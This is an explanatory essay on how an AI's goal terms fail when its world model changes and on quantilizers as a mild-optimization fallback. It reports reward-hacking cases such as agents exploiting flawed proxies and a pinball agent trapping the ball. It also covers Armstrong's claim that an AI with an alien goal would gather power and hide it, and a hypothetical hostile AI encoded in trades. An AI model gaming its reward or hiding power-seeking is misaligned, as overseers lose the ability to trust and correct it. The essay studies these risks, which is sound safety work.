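# Quantilization as a fallback when an AI's value terms fail, and base distributions defined in an outdated world model

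## Value terms, changed world models and the need for a fallback

An artificial agent chooses its actions using a world model, the set of things, properties and laws with which it describes and predicts its surroundings. Many writers call this the agent's ontology. The agent's goal uses the same vocabulary. A designer who wants an AI to protect people or make diamonds has to write the goal with value terms, which are words or variables meant to refer to the things the goal is about, such as people or diamonds. But world models improve, and a better one may not include something the goal mentions. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in a world model it has since replaced. What should it do when it learns that a term in its goal does not fit the world?

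The agent can try to repair the goal by working out what the old term corresponds to in the new model. Repair may take time or fail, and the agent will usually go on acting in the meantime. So it also needs a fallback, a rule to follow from when a value term fails until someone repairs it. One candidate is the quantilizer, an AI design that samples from the best-scoring part of a trusted distribution of human-like actions instead of taking the single highest-scoring action. Whether a quantilizer suits this role depends first on how value terms fail.

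People go through crises of this kind too. LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the preferences that depended on it. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, adds that she may well keep helping the poor, now out of common decency. People have several reasons for most of what they do, so they seldom stop when they lose one. An artificial agent with a single written goal has no other reasons to fall back on unless its designers supply them.

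### Terms that name nothing and terms that name two things

Philosophers of science worked on a version of this problem well before anyone posed it for machines. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, treated a new scientific term as a name for whatever plays a certain role. To find what plays that role, one takes the theory that introduced the term, replaces its new terms with variables, and looks for things in the world that make the resulting formula true. There may be exactly one such set of things, none, or more than one.

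Phlogiston is the standard example of empty reference, where a term refers to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning and rusting as the escape of phlogiston, a fire-like element they believed combustible substances contained. The increase in mass during these processes was evidence against the theory, and chemists abandoned it by the end of the century, after Antoine Lavoisier's experiments. Nothing in the world plays the role that the theory gave phlogiston, so for Lewis the word names nothing. A machine built in 1750 to keep phlogiston out of a workshop would therefore have had a goal about something that doesn't exist. Pärnpuu gives the examples of a medieval agent ordered to eradicate disease by eradicating witches and an agent sent to find the sister of a man who has no sister.

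"Mass" went wrong in another way. Newtonian physicists had one quantity where relativity has two: proper mass (or rest mass), which is the same for every observer, and relativistic mass, which grows with speed. Field (1973) discussed such cases in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) reports the conclusion that the Newtonians' word did not determinately refer to either quantity but "partially" referred to both, which is called split reference. At everyday speeds the two quantities are so nearly equal that no Newtonian had reason to choose between them. But suppose an agent is ordered to keep the mass of a certain body under 1.2 kilograms, and the body has a proper mass of 1 kilogram. At six tenths of the speed of light, its relativistic mass is 1.25 kilograms. The agent has then obeyed the order if "mass" means proper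 mass and disobeyed it if "mass" means relativistic mass, and nothing in the order settles which is meant.

Lewis would have been stricter here than Field. If several sets of things fit a theory equally well, Lewis thought any choice among them would be arbitrary, and concluded that the theory's terms also name nothing in that case. This may be only a question of classification for the philosophy of language, but it matters for an agent, because an empty term leaves it no candidate goal, while a split term leaves at least two, which agree in most of the cases the designers had in mind.

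It is also not always clear that a term has failed. Lewis allowed that a term might name whatever comes nearest to playing its role, provided it comes near enough, but he gave no measure of "near enough". According to causal theories of reference, a word refers to whatever was present when speakers first applied it. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, objects that this would make "phlogiston" refer to de-oxygenated gas, when in fact it refers to nothing. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that some central terms of the phlogiston theory can count as referring after all. Papineau thinks most scientific terms have blurred definitions, which does no harm as long as every way of sharpening the definition picks out the same thing. When this condition fails, his remedy is to tighten the definition. For a value term, whoever does this must choose what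 to value as well as what to call things. Pärnpuu imagines a medical AI that defines humans as biological organisms with certain DNA and body parts, and then meets patients with artificial limbs and brain chips. The AI could not work out whom to treat by learning more biology.

### De Blanc's translation map

The first formal treatment for artificial agents came from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent has an old world model O₀ and a utility function U that assigns a number to each state of O₀. It now has a better model, O₁, over which U says nothing. De Blanc's proposal is to build a translation map φ that leads from the new model back to the old one, and to evaluate each new state by way of its old counterparts. The map is stochastic: for a state of O₁ it returns a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The new utility function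 is the composition U∘φ, in which the value of a new state t is the average

(U∘φ)(t) = Σₛ φ(s | t) U(s),

taken over the old states s.

The agent then needs to find φ, the map from new states to old ones. De Blanc works with finite models. At each step, a model receives a motor symbol (the agent's action), moves to a hidden state, and emits a sensor symbol (what the agent observes). For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the transition probabilities between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Only the structure of the two models matters, not the names of their states. De Blanc asks that each model be able to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in O₁, the agent should be able to translate its present state into O₀, run the action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction that O₁ gives directly. The same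 should hold in the other direction. This requires a second map ψ, from old states to new ones, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The two models should also lead to similar predictions about what the agent will observe.

To measure how far a simulation misses, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), a standard measure of how badly a distribution Q approximates a distribution P. It is zero when the two agree, and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. Summed over the columns of the matrices, the quantity to minimize is

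Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the matrix dimensions clash. The version here follows the paper's verbal description.)

The worked example is a corridor. The agent starts with a model of four cells in a row. It can step left or right, it stays put if it walks into an end wall, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting values, and the runs settled on several different local optima. The best of them gave this map:

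| New cell | Old cell or cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The composed utility is 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what anyone would want.

This example is an easy one, though, because the sensors can identify the goal's location. If the goal is moved to the old cell 2, the same map gives the new cells utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The agent now gets half credit for standing in the middle of the corridor, which is a by-product of how the two models fit together and reflects nothing that its designers wanted. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the middle cell of the five maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and most of the remaining probability goes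 to its two neighbours.

In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it premature to look for specific algorithms because choosing a world model involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had picked the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. However, the sum includes both directions of simulation, so exchanging the old and new models leaves the total unchanged. A later critic considered a line of ten positions that turns out to have a hundred, with utility rising toward one end. If each block of ten new positions maps to one old position, the composed utility is constant within each block, and the agent has no reason to move within it. A stochastic map can smooth the jumps between blocks, but the fitting procedure doesn't require it to.

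De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, covers only one class of models, and requires too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's motor and sensor symbols stay fixed. The method relies heavily on this assumption, because the shared actions and observations are the only link between the two models once the state names are discarded. The formula does not cover an agent that acquires a new camera or arm along with its new model of physics. One could avoid translation by defining the utility function over the agent's percepts, which do not change when the model does. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about the outside world, and an agent with a goal about its own inputs may manipulate them.

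The most important gap for a fallback is that the map always returns an answer, however poor the match. Every state of the new model receives some distribution over old states, so U∘φ is always a complete utility function. Given a goal about phlogiston, the procedure would return a goal about something in modern chemistry. A large divergence remaining after the fitting might serve as a warning, but de Blanc sets no level at which the agent should distrust the map, and the overall fit can be good even when the fit is bad at the one state the goal is about.

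### When the translation goes wrong

LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* page lists an informal typology, posted on 13 October 2011, in which the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked how bad things could get if methods like de Blanc's fail. He thought the danger would be greatest if the new utility function resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to notice the change. With only a little noise, the danger is still high, though safety precautions written into the utility function might partly survive. The danger is also very high if the function becomes alien but the AI can still influence its value, because an agent with almost any goal has reason to gather power and hide that it is doing so, although the strangeness of the goal might give it away. The most severe crises are less dangerous. If the crisis scrambles the function so thoroughly that no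 action affects its value, the danger is low. If the AI cannot understand the new world at all, it can do nothing and poses no threat, but Armstrong thought this very unlikely, since the AI's own reasoning led it to the new model.

The mild-looking end of this scale drew the sharpest replies. Armstrong had supposed that an AI unable to influence its utility would probably become catatonic. One commenter answered that an AI whose values are merely very hard to influence would not, because it might amass resources to find out whether influence was possible, or act for the sake of improbable worlds in which it was. Armstrong replied that he meant impossibility, not difficulty. Another commenter pointed out that parts of an AI can go on behaving coherently after its top-level goal has stopped making sense. A subsystem for managing memory, for example, might end up directing the whole AI. On this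 view, designers have to build in harmless shutdown beforehand. If this is right, and it seems hard to dispute, an agent without a planned fallback will still fall back on some behavior, but nobody will have chosen it.

A commenter on the same post raised the more basic objection that many of these crises could never occur. Armstrong seemed to be describing an AI whose designers had specified its prior (its starting probabilities over how the world might be) and its utility function in the same world model. The commenter argued that such an agent can never abandon that model. If evidence does not fit the model, the agent will either become more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, build an explanation from the model's original elements. Its utility function still applies in both cases.

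The argument is sound for agents that only update probabilities within one fixed space of hypotheses, over which their utility is also defined. It does not cover an agent that exchanges one model for another, as de Blanc's does, or one that learns its world model separately from its goal. The commenter thought the single-model design unlikely. An agent with that design avoids the crisis but not necessarily the harm, since its utility function may no longer correspond to reality as its designers intended. For example, an agent with a goal about temperature might be able to conceive only of classical particles. It would explain quantum experiments by positing some elaborate arrangement of classical particles, and would then go on regulating the "temperature" of those posited particles. Because no value term ever fails within the agent's own model, a fallback triggered by such a failure would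 never start.

### What a fallback must do

The cases above suggest three requirements for a fallback in agents that can register a failure. First, its definition must not use the failed term. "Avoid harming persons until we have settled what a person is" does not qualify, and a safety rule or a measure of side effects can have the same problem less visibly if it relies on the term somewhere in its workings. Second, the fallback should do little harm while it runs. This is difficult for an agent whose remaining goal may be a noisy copy of the original; Armstrong ranked strenuous pursuit of such a goal as most dangerous. Third, the fallback should still be of some use, because people will have come to depend on the agent's work, and operators have good reason to disable a safeguard that makes a system worthless whenever its model of physics improves.

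The requirements for a fallback conflict, because an agent that can rely less on its goal has less basis for telling useful actions from useless ones. The main candidates are to stop, to ask a human, to choose the action with the best worst case across the remaining interpretations of the goal, and to optimize mildly, as a quantilizer does, by deliberately limiting how hard the agent pursues what is left of the goal.

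## How a quantilizer works and what it guarantees

An agent that optimizes mildly needs a rule for how mildly to optimize. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer's rule in 2015. Taylor was concerned with goals that leave something out. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's workshop paper on the design, gives the example of an AI that has to win money on the stock market and whose utility function has no term for market crashes. If causing a crash is the most profitable plan, a maximizer will do it. A failed value term can leave a similar gap. The agent can still compute its proxy utility U, but this score may now omit something people care about, and nobody knows in advance which actions will expose the omission.

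### Ranking, cutting and sampling

The agent starts with a list of possible actions and a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person in the agent's position would take it. The agent sorts the actions by expected utility, best first. It then works down the list, adding up the base probabilities until the total reaches the quantile q, and discards everything below that point. It draws one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If an action straddles the cutoff, only the part of its probability above the cutoff counts.

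The quantile is a share of probability, so the number of actions on the list doesn't matter. A million bizarre schemes can take up very little of the top tenth if people almost never try any of them.

Suppose an AI has to raise a small shop's profits, and U counts only money. The last two columns show how often a quantilizer would take each action.

| Action | U | γ | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
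| Empty a rival's bank account | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Bargain with the supplier | 12 | 0.0299 | 0.299 | 0.99 |
| Open on Sundays | 8 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Rearrange the shelves | 3 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and U averages 2.4. The average rises to 9.3 at q = 0.1 and to 12.9 at q = 0.01. As q approaches zero, the agent becomes a maximizer over the actions with nonzero base probability, and it empties the rival's account every time.

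### The bound on hidden cost

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, the harm that U leaves out. It is never negative. The designers do not know c, but they assume that its average under the base distribution is at most k. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. An action wholly above the cut has Q(a) = γ(a)/q, an action that straddles the cut has less, and a discarded action has zero. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Multiplying by c(a) and summing over all actions gives

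Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ γ(a) c(a) ≤ k/q.

In the shop, suppose that emptying the rival's account does hidden damage of 1,000 and that the other actions do none. Emptying the account has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, so k = 0.1. A quantilizer's expected hidden damage is then at most 1 at q = 0.1 and 10 at q = 0.01. The quantilizers in the table reach these limits exactly, because emptying the account also has the highest score. A maximizer does the full 1,000 of damage. After subtracting hidden damage, the average result is 2.3 for plain imitation, 8.3 at q = 0.1, 2.9 at q = 0.01 and −900 for the maximizer.

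The proof doesn't depend on U, so the bound would hold even for a quantilizer that ranked its actions at random, although such an agent would be no more useful than the base distribution. This independence from U is probably the design's most attractive property for a fallback, since U is the part of the agent that has come into doubt.

The bound also addresses an old objection to satisficing, the policy of accepting any action that scores above some threshold. A satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, since that would score well enough. A quantilizer could do the same, but with at most 1/q times the probability of that action under γ. If building a maximizer is a bizarre thing to do under γ, as MIRI puts it, the quantilizer will rarely do it.

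### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also showed that the quantilizer gets as much expected utility as this kind of safety allows. Suppose the designers know nothing about the hidden cost, so they require the agent's expected cost to be at most 1/q times the expected cost under γ for every non-negative cost function. Any rule P that makes some action a* more than 1/q times as likely as γ does will break this limit for some cost function. If the cost is 1/γ(a*) at a* and zero everywhere else, the expected cost is 1 under γ but P(a*)/γ(a*) under P, which is more than 1/q. Every acceptable rule must therefore keep the probability of each action a at or below γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility under this cap by filling the best action up to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

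More familiar compromises between imitation and optimization lack this protection. For example, an agent that maximizes U plus a bonus for actions likely under γ still picks a single action, and the hidden harm may be concentrated in that action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that when the possible actions form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, so any rule that picks just one has no limit on its losses.

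Another compromise lets the agent choose a distribution over actions and penalizes it for departing from γ. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which argues that optimizing a proxy reward to a suitably limited degree can still improve on the status quo, analyses an agent that maximizes λ times its expected proxy reward minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a base distribution. Such an agent multiplies each action's base probability by e^(λU) and rescales. The penalty applies to the average departure from γ, so a rare action with a very high score can still become far more likely. In the shop, this agent empties the rival's account 1.3 percent of the time at λ = 0.05 and 62 percent of the time at λ = 0.1. Even at λ = 0.05, its average U of 4.1 and expected hidden cost of 12.9 are both worse than those of the quantilizer with q = 0.01.

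Best-of-n sampling, a common way to choose among a language model's answers, comes closer to a quantilizer. The model writes n answers, and a second model, the reward model, picks the one it scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives formulas that imply this makes an answer at rank u, on a scale from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This factor never exceeds n, so the expected hidden cost is at most nk. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit and scores slightly better. With n = 10, its choice lies on average at the 95th percentile of the base distribution, compared with the 91st for best-of-n.

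Quantilization is optimal only when designers know nothing about the hidden cost beyond its average. Designers who know more can sometimes do better. For example, best-of-n selects bad answers when the reward model is accurate only on typical ones, so *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers about which the reward model is uncertain. This uncertainty gives designers information about where the errors lie, which Taylor's theorem assumes they lack.

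### U as an estimate, and the option of not acting

In January 2016 Taylor reached the same agent by another route. The starting point was Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone puts pressure on the measure. Here U is an estimate of a true objective V. The designers do not know V, but they trust the estimate to be accurate on average over the base distribution:

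E_γ |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ k.

Taylor then supposes that an adversary who knows the agent's strategy picks the worst V that satisfies this condition. The adversary gains nothing by making V higher than U anywhere, so the error U − V is never negative and plays the part of the hidden cost. The worst thing the adversary can do is load the whole error onto the action whose probability the agent has raised most. If the agent has raised it by a factor of 1/q, the loss is k/q. So the agent can count on

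E_Q[U] − k/q,

and its best strategy is a quantilizer with whatever q makes this largest. The agent may also do nothing, which has a value of zero. It acts only if the best quantilizer has a guaranteed value above zero.

In the shop, with k = 0.1, the guaranteed value peaks at q = 0.03, where it is just under 9. The agent acts exactly when the average of U under γ, counting negative values as zero, exceeds k. Multiplying the formula by q shows why. For the agent to act, the actions above the cut must contribute more than k to the base average of U, and their contribution is largest when the agent keeps every action with positive utility. For the shop this average is 2.38, so the agent would stay idle if the designers thought the estimate could be off by 3 on average.

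A built-in stopping rule is useful in a fallback, but this one compares U with k, so it requires a trustworthy scale for both and a meaningful zero. The choice of q depends on the same numbers.

A quantilizer could also discard the very top of the ranking, where suspiciously good actions collect. This would have removed the disastrous action in the shop example. According to one reply in the forum thread *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end*, whether to do this depends on the assumed shape of the error. If designers know only the average error under γ, the top actions are no more suspect than any others with the same base probability, and keeping them gives the best guarantee. If they have reason to think the estimate gets worse faster than this assumption allows, removing the top can be optimal.

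Assuming an adversary can also give a quantilizer a reason to keep randomizing. For an agent that maximizes expected U, a random mixture of actions is never better than the best action in it, so a capable agent able to rewrite itself would remove the randomness. In *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, the agent instead rates each distribution over actions by its worst-case expected value across all utility functions that are close enough to U on average under γ. Any single action rates badly because some function in this set gives it a very low value. Spreading probability over many actions reduces the loss from such low values. Randomizing is therefore the best strategy by the agent's own standard, so the agent has no reason to stop.

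A commenter on the same post thought that this does not address the hard part, which is finding a γ for which the bound holds. If the bound holds, an ordinary quantilizer that picks one policy at the outset is also stable, because any policy that builds a harmful optimizer must be rare under γ. But simple distributions over policies do not clearly separate the policies that build optimizers from the rest, and policies that build optimizers could make up most of the top of the ranking.

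### What the guarantee assumes

The bound is a theorem, but it assumes that the base distribution is safe on average, which may not be true even of ordinary human conduct. Taylor considered the possibility that everyday actions have enormous remote consequences, some very good and some very bad. Suppose half of them eventually do a million units of good and the other half do a million units of harm. The good and harm cancel out on average, but the hidden cost function counts only the harm, so k is 500,000. At q = 0.1 the limit, k/q, is 5 million, which is more harm than any single action could do. A quantilizer might keep most of the expected harm while losing the expected good that used to balance it.

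The bound also treats the harm from an action as a fixed number, no matter who takes the action or how many others do the same. People seldom set off a fire alarm, and when they do there is usually a fire. The average harm from alarms under γ is therefore tiny, but an agent that sets one off for some other reason causes a panic that this average does not include. Similarly, one trader who sells a stock does no harm, but ten thousand copies of one AI that all sell it in the same minute may start the crash in Taylor's example.

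The remaining premise is that the agent makes few choices, ideally only one.

### Many choices in a row

Suppose an agent makes five separate choices and quantilizes each at q = 0.1. Each step can become up to ten times as likely as under γ, so a particular sequence of five can become up to 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely. If the agent instead quantilizes once over whole five-step plans, no sequence becomes more than ten times as likely. A harmful sequence with a base probability of 1 in 1,000,000 can therefore reach a probability of 1 in 10 under five separate draws, but at most 1 in 100,000 under a single draw.

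Taylor compares separate and joint quantilization using a two-round game in which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 each round and receives that much utility. The base distribution is uniform and q is one eighth. An agent that quantilizes each round separately picks two numbers above 0.875. An agent that quantilizes the pair picks any two numbers that add up to at least 1.5. If all the hidden cost comes from cases where both numbers exceed 0.875, separate quantilization multiplies the base distribution's expected cost by 64, and joint quantilization multiplies it by 8.

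If the costs of separate choices add up, the total cost is at most 1/q times the total under γ, because each choice obeys its own bound. But Taylor gives a case in which assuming that costs add up would be disastrous. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. Unknown to the designers, another computer records every sale as a 1 and every purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a hostile AI, that AI starts running. A designer who made that assumption would expect at most twice the usual harm, because no single trade is more than twice as likely as under γ. But the probability of the whole sequence has risen by a factor of two to the power of a million.

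Taylor did not think that separate quantilization would produce this sequence, and suspected that it is usually harmless. The open problem is to find an assumption about costs that permits separate quantilization but rules out cases like this one.

Quantilizing whole plans is safer but gives up much of the benefit. Suppose a plan has five steps whose scores are independent and follow the same bell curve. Picking each step from its top tenth raises the total score by an average of 8.8 standard deviations of a single step, while picking the whole plan from the top tenth of plans raises it by only 3.9. The ratio between these gains grows with the square root of the number of steps, so over a hundred steps, quantilizing the whole plan keeps only a tenth of the gain from quantilizing each step. An agent that runs for months as a fallback would make far more than a hundred choices, so it would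 keep an even smaller share.

### Quantilizing a policy

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version for agents that act over time. It uses a finite Markov decision process, a standard model in which the agent moves between states, collects a reward R(s) in each state s, and influences where it goes next by its actions. In place of a base distribution over single actions there is a reference policy σ, a complete rule for how to act, such as a person's habits. Each state carries an unknown penalty, and the designers assume that its average over time under σ is at most k. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that a policy π spends in state s, with later moments counting for less. In the worst case the whole penalty sits on the state that π favours most in comparison with σ, so π can guarantee

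Σₛ Z_π(s) R(s) − k · maxₛ [Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s)].

Kosoy's agent follows a policy that maximizes this quantity. If σ spends 1 percent of its time in some state and π spends 5 percent there, the ratio is 5. If no other state has a higher ratio, π's average penalty is at most 5k. If π visits a state that σ never visits, its average penalty has no guaranteed limit.

The agent can no longer just keep a top fraction of a list, because the environment limits which mixtures of states a policy can produce. Kosoy's version otherwise behaves much like ordinary optimization. When the weight on later rewards shrinks by a constant factor at each step, the agent can choose its actions from its current state alone, though it may need to randomize. An algorithm can compute the guaranteed value, and approximate the policy as closely as desired, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

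This removes the compounding for harms that depend on the current state. The million trades would still be allowed if the state recorded only the latest trade. If the state included the contents of the file, σ would almost never reach the state where the file holds the dangerous program, so a policy that steered there would have an extremely high ratio. The designers therefore have to include in the state everything that harm might depend on, which is hard to do when their world model has just turned out to be wrong.

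*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017) describes a pitfall specific to sampling whole policies. It considers agents whose observed reward is false in a few "corrupt" states. If there are many ways to reach one corrupt state with a high reward, most of the high-scoring policies may exploit that state, and choosing among them at random gives no protection. In Taylor's terms, a base distribution over those policies would have a large k. The paper's solution is to ensure that the candidate policies get their rewards from different states.

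In the simple case where the agent can stay in any state, it explores every state and then settles in a random one whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt and high rewards are common enough, this agent loses at most about 0.06 of a possible reward of 1 per step. Agents that seek the highest observed reward can lose nearly all of it. In small simulations on a grid of 25 tiles with one corrupt tile and four genuine goal tiles, the quantilizing agents averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, while Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, got stuck on the corrupt tile and averaged 0.009. With only one goal tile, the quantilizing agents scored between 0.05 and 0.38, because randomizing helps much less when there are few good options.

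### When the unstated part of the reward can also add

In Taylor's setting, whatever U leaves out can only make things worse. Carey drops this assumption and takes the true reward to be U(a) + I(a), where the unstated part I may be positive or negative. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, and the average of I over them is at least −k. This bound reflects the idea that a good teacher may forget to mention something but will still demonstrate it.

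If the unstated part, I, can only subtract value, the quantilizer has the best guarantee, as before. If it can also add value, up to some amount b, then b − I is never negative and averages at most k + b over the demonstrations. The earlier proof therefore applies to b − I, and the worst expected loss from the unstated part grows from k/q to k/q + (1 − q)b/q. With k = 0.1, q = 0.1 and b = 1, the limit rises from 1 to 10. This happens because, as in Taylor's worry about remote consequences, unstated benefits in the demonstrations can mask equally large unstated harms, and a quantilizer may drop the benefits and keep the harms.

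The other two cases do not favor quantilization. If the unstated part can add without limit but never subtracts more than b, the designers should either maximize U, which guarantees the highest value of U, minus b, or imitate the demonstrations, which guarantees their average U, minus k. No mixture guarantees more than the better of these two. Carey's theorem is stated more strongly, but the proof supports only this. If the unstated part has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation guarantees anything. Every other strategy makes some action rarer than in the demonstrations, and that action's hidden benefits might have made up for the hidden harms of the rest.

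Which case applies depends on the job. An autonomous agent with broad powers could do unlimited good, as well as harm, that its scores leave out, which favors imitation. A narrow task may fit Taylor's assumption if a result moderately better than a person's is good enough and the agent does not crowd out rare and very valuable things people would have done. The scores must also differ enough between common actions to make it worth departing from imitation.

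Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, an agent had to drive out of a valley quickly, but its proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick the designers did not want. Agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited all three flaws. The car stayed on the right-hand hill away from the finish, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

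Carey built the quantilizers by training networks to imitate the best-scoring share of recorded human attempts. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks but did less well against plain imitation. At q = 0.01 the Hopper quantilizer did much better than an imitator of all the recordings, but larger quantiles made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The Video Pinball result is awkward because the guarantee applied only to that task, the only one where the unstated part of the reward could only subtract.

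However, the guarantee covers an ideal quantilizer, and these networks were approximations trained on a limited number of recordings. Carey had 380 pinball games, so the best 1% is about four. A small quantile therefore leaves such a system very little to learn from, and it also permits a higher hidden cost.

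## When to switch to mild optimization, and what is left to rank

An agent with a fallback needs a signal to start using it. De Blanc's translation map cannot provide one, because it returns a complete utility function however badly the two world models match. Armstrong comes closer to a usable rule in *Generalised models*, a short series of forum posts that began in 2020. He describes how a goal written for one imperfect model can have several reasonable successors in the next, which he calls splintering, and proposes that an AI act more cautiously when this happens.

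### How a reward function splinters

Armstrong defines a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas. E is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. Newtonian mechanics, for example, holds only where relativistic and quantum effects make little difference. Q gives the probability of some features given others.

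A refinement of M is a second model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, that covers at least the same environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A function p maps a subset of the environments in E* to their counterparts in E, and every environment in E is the counterpart of at least one in E*. For example, the van der Waals equation is more accurate than the ideal gas law because it adds a feature for the volume of the gas's own molecules, and p drops this feature. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen can therefore have the same counterpart in the old model. Like de Blanc's φ, p maps from the new model to the old one, but it is undefined for new environments that have no old counterpart, so it does not assign them a value.

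Now let R be a reward function on the old model. An extension of R is a reward function R* on the new model that gives the same rewards wherever the old model applied:

R*(e) = R(p(e)).

Everywhere else, R* can take any values. An extension is natural if it is simple to define in terms of the new features and matches the old rewards at least approximately. R splinters when its natural extensions disagree about some of the new environments.

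Armstrong illustrates this with an AI that counts red cubes in a world of red cubes and blue eggs. The cubes are smooth and dark, while the eggs are furry and glow. At first the AI's model includes only colour and texture, and its reward is the number of red objects. A refined model adds shape and glow. The AI could now count red things, smooth things, cubes or dark things, or take a weighted average of the four counts. Every object so far has either all four properties or none of them, so these counts agree and the reward has not splintered. Then the AI finds a red cube with fur. Counting by colour now gives a higher total than counting by texture, so the reward has splintered.

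If contrived extensions counted too, every reward would splinter constantly. One new, ordinary red cube would be enough, since "count the red objects except this one" also fits everything the AI has seen before. Armstrong therefore considers only natural extensions, but he acknowledges that the definition depends heavily on what "simple" and "approximately" mean. He suggests measuring the degree of splintering instead of giving a yes or no.

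The result also depends on which two models the agent compares. Suppose the AI knows only about colour when it leaves its training room for a wider world, where colour and shape vary independently. It continues to count red objects, and this is still the natural way to continue when it later learns about shape, so neither step splinters the reward. But a direct comparison with the training room shows that the reward there could equally well have been for cubes. Armstrong therefore wants the AI to compare its current model directly with a model of its training environment. An agent that checks only its latest update could accumulate many small changes without ever triggering its fallback, even if its current model differs greatly from the one it had in training.

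### Tying caution to splintering

Under the heading "A time for conservatism", Armstrong argues that there is no good guide to how cautious quantilizers and similar designs should be, and proposes using splintering as the guide. An AI should become conservative when its reward has several natural extensions that disagree, and very conservative when the reward splinters a lot. For a quantilizer, this would mean raising q towards 1 as the extensions disagree more.

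He gives no formula that turns a degree of splintering into a value of q. He has, however, proposed a way to measure the degree. Each candidate reward r gets a weight f(r), which is larger the simpler r is and the better it fits the examples from which the AI learned its goal. Let m(r) be the highest expected value of r that the AI could reach by pursuing r. The measure is

Σᵣ f(r) m(r) − m(Σᵣ f(r) r).

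The first term adds up what the AI could achieve by pursuing each candidate separately, and the second is what it could achieve by pursuing their weighted sum. The difference is zero if a single course of action is best for every candidate, and it grows as the candidates conflict more. Armstrong would have the AI conclude that its reward has splintered once the difference passes a threshold. But the difference is in units of reward, so if every reward doubles and the weights stay the same, it doubles too, even though the candidates disagree exactly as they did before. The quantile has no such units, so a designer who wants to link the two must first decide how much lost reward counts as a lot.

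A graded rule suits the range of changes an agent can meet. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview, Armstrong places all these changes on a continuum. At one end is a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car. At the other are new world models in which it is unclear what to do with the old concepts. Energy kept a recognizable successor after relativity, but the everyday notion of temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the sensation of hot or cold.

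### Changes the agent misses or notices late

The rule can work only if the agent notices that something has changed. Koen Holtman, a computing scientist and systems architect, raised this objection in the discussion under Armstrong's post. He thought that measures of uncertainty were very good at suppressing all kinds of failures, but would disappoint anyone who expected them to detect every bad situation in advance. Armstrong replied that he wanted to automate the whole process of navigating such situations, including detection, which would be "a matter of degree".

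This reply helps when the agent has weak evidence of a change, which can raise q a little, but not when it has no evidence. Getting systems to know what they don't know is an open research problem, according to CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs on machine learning.

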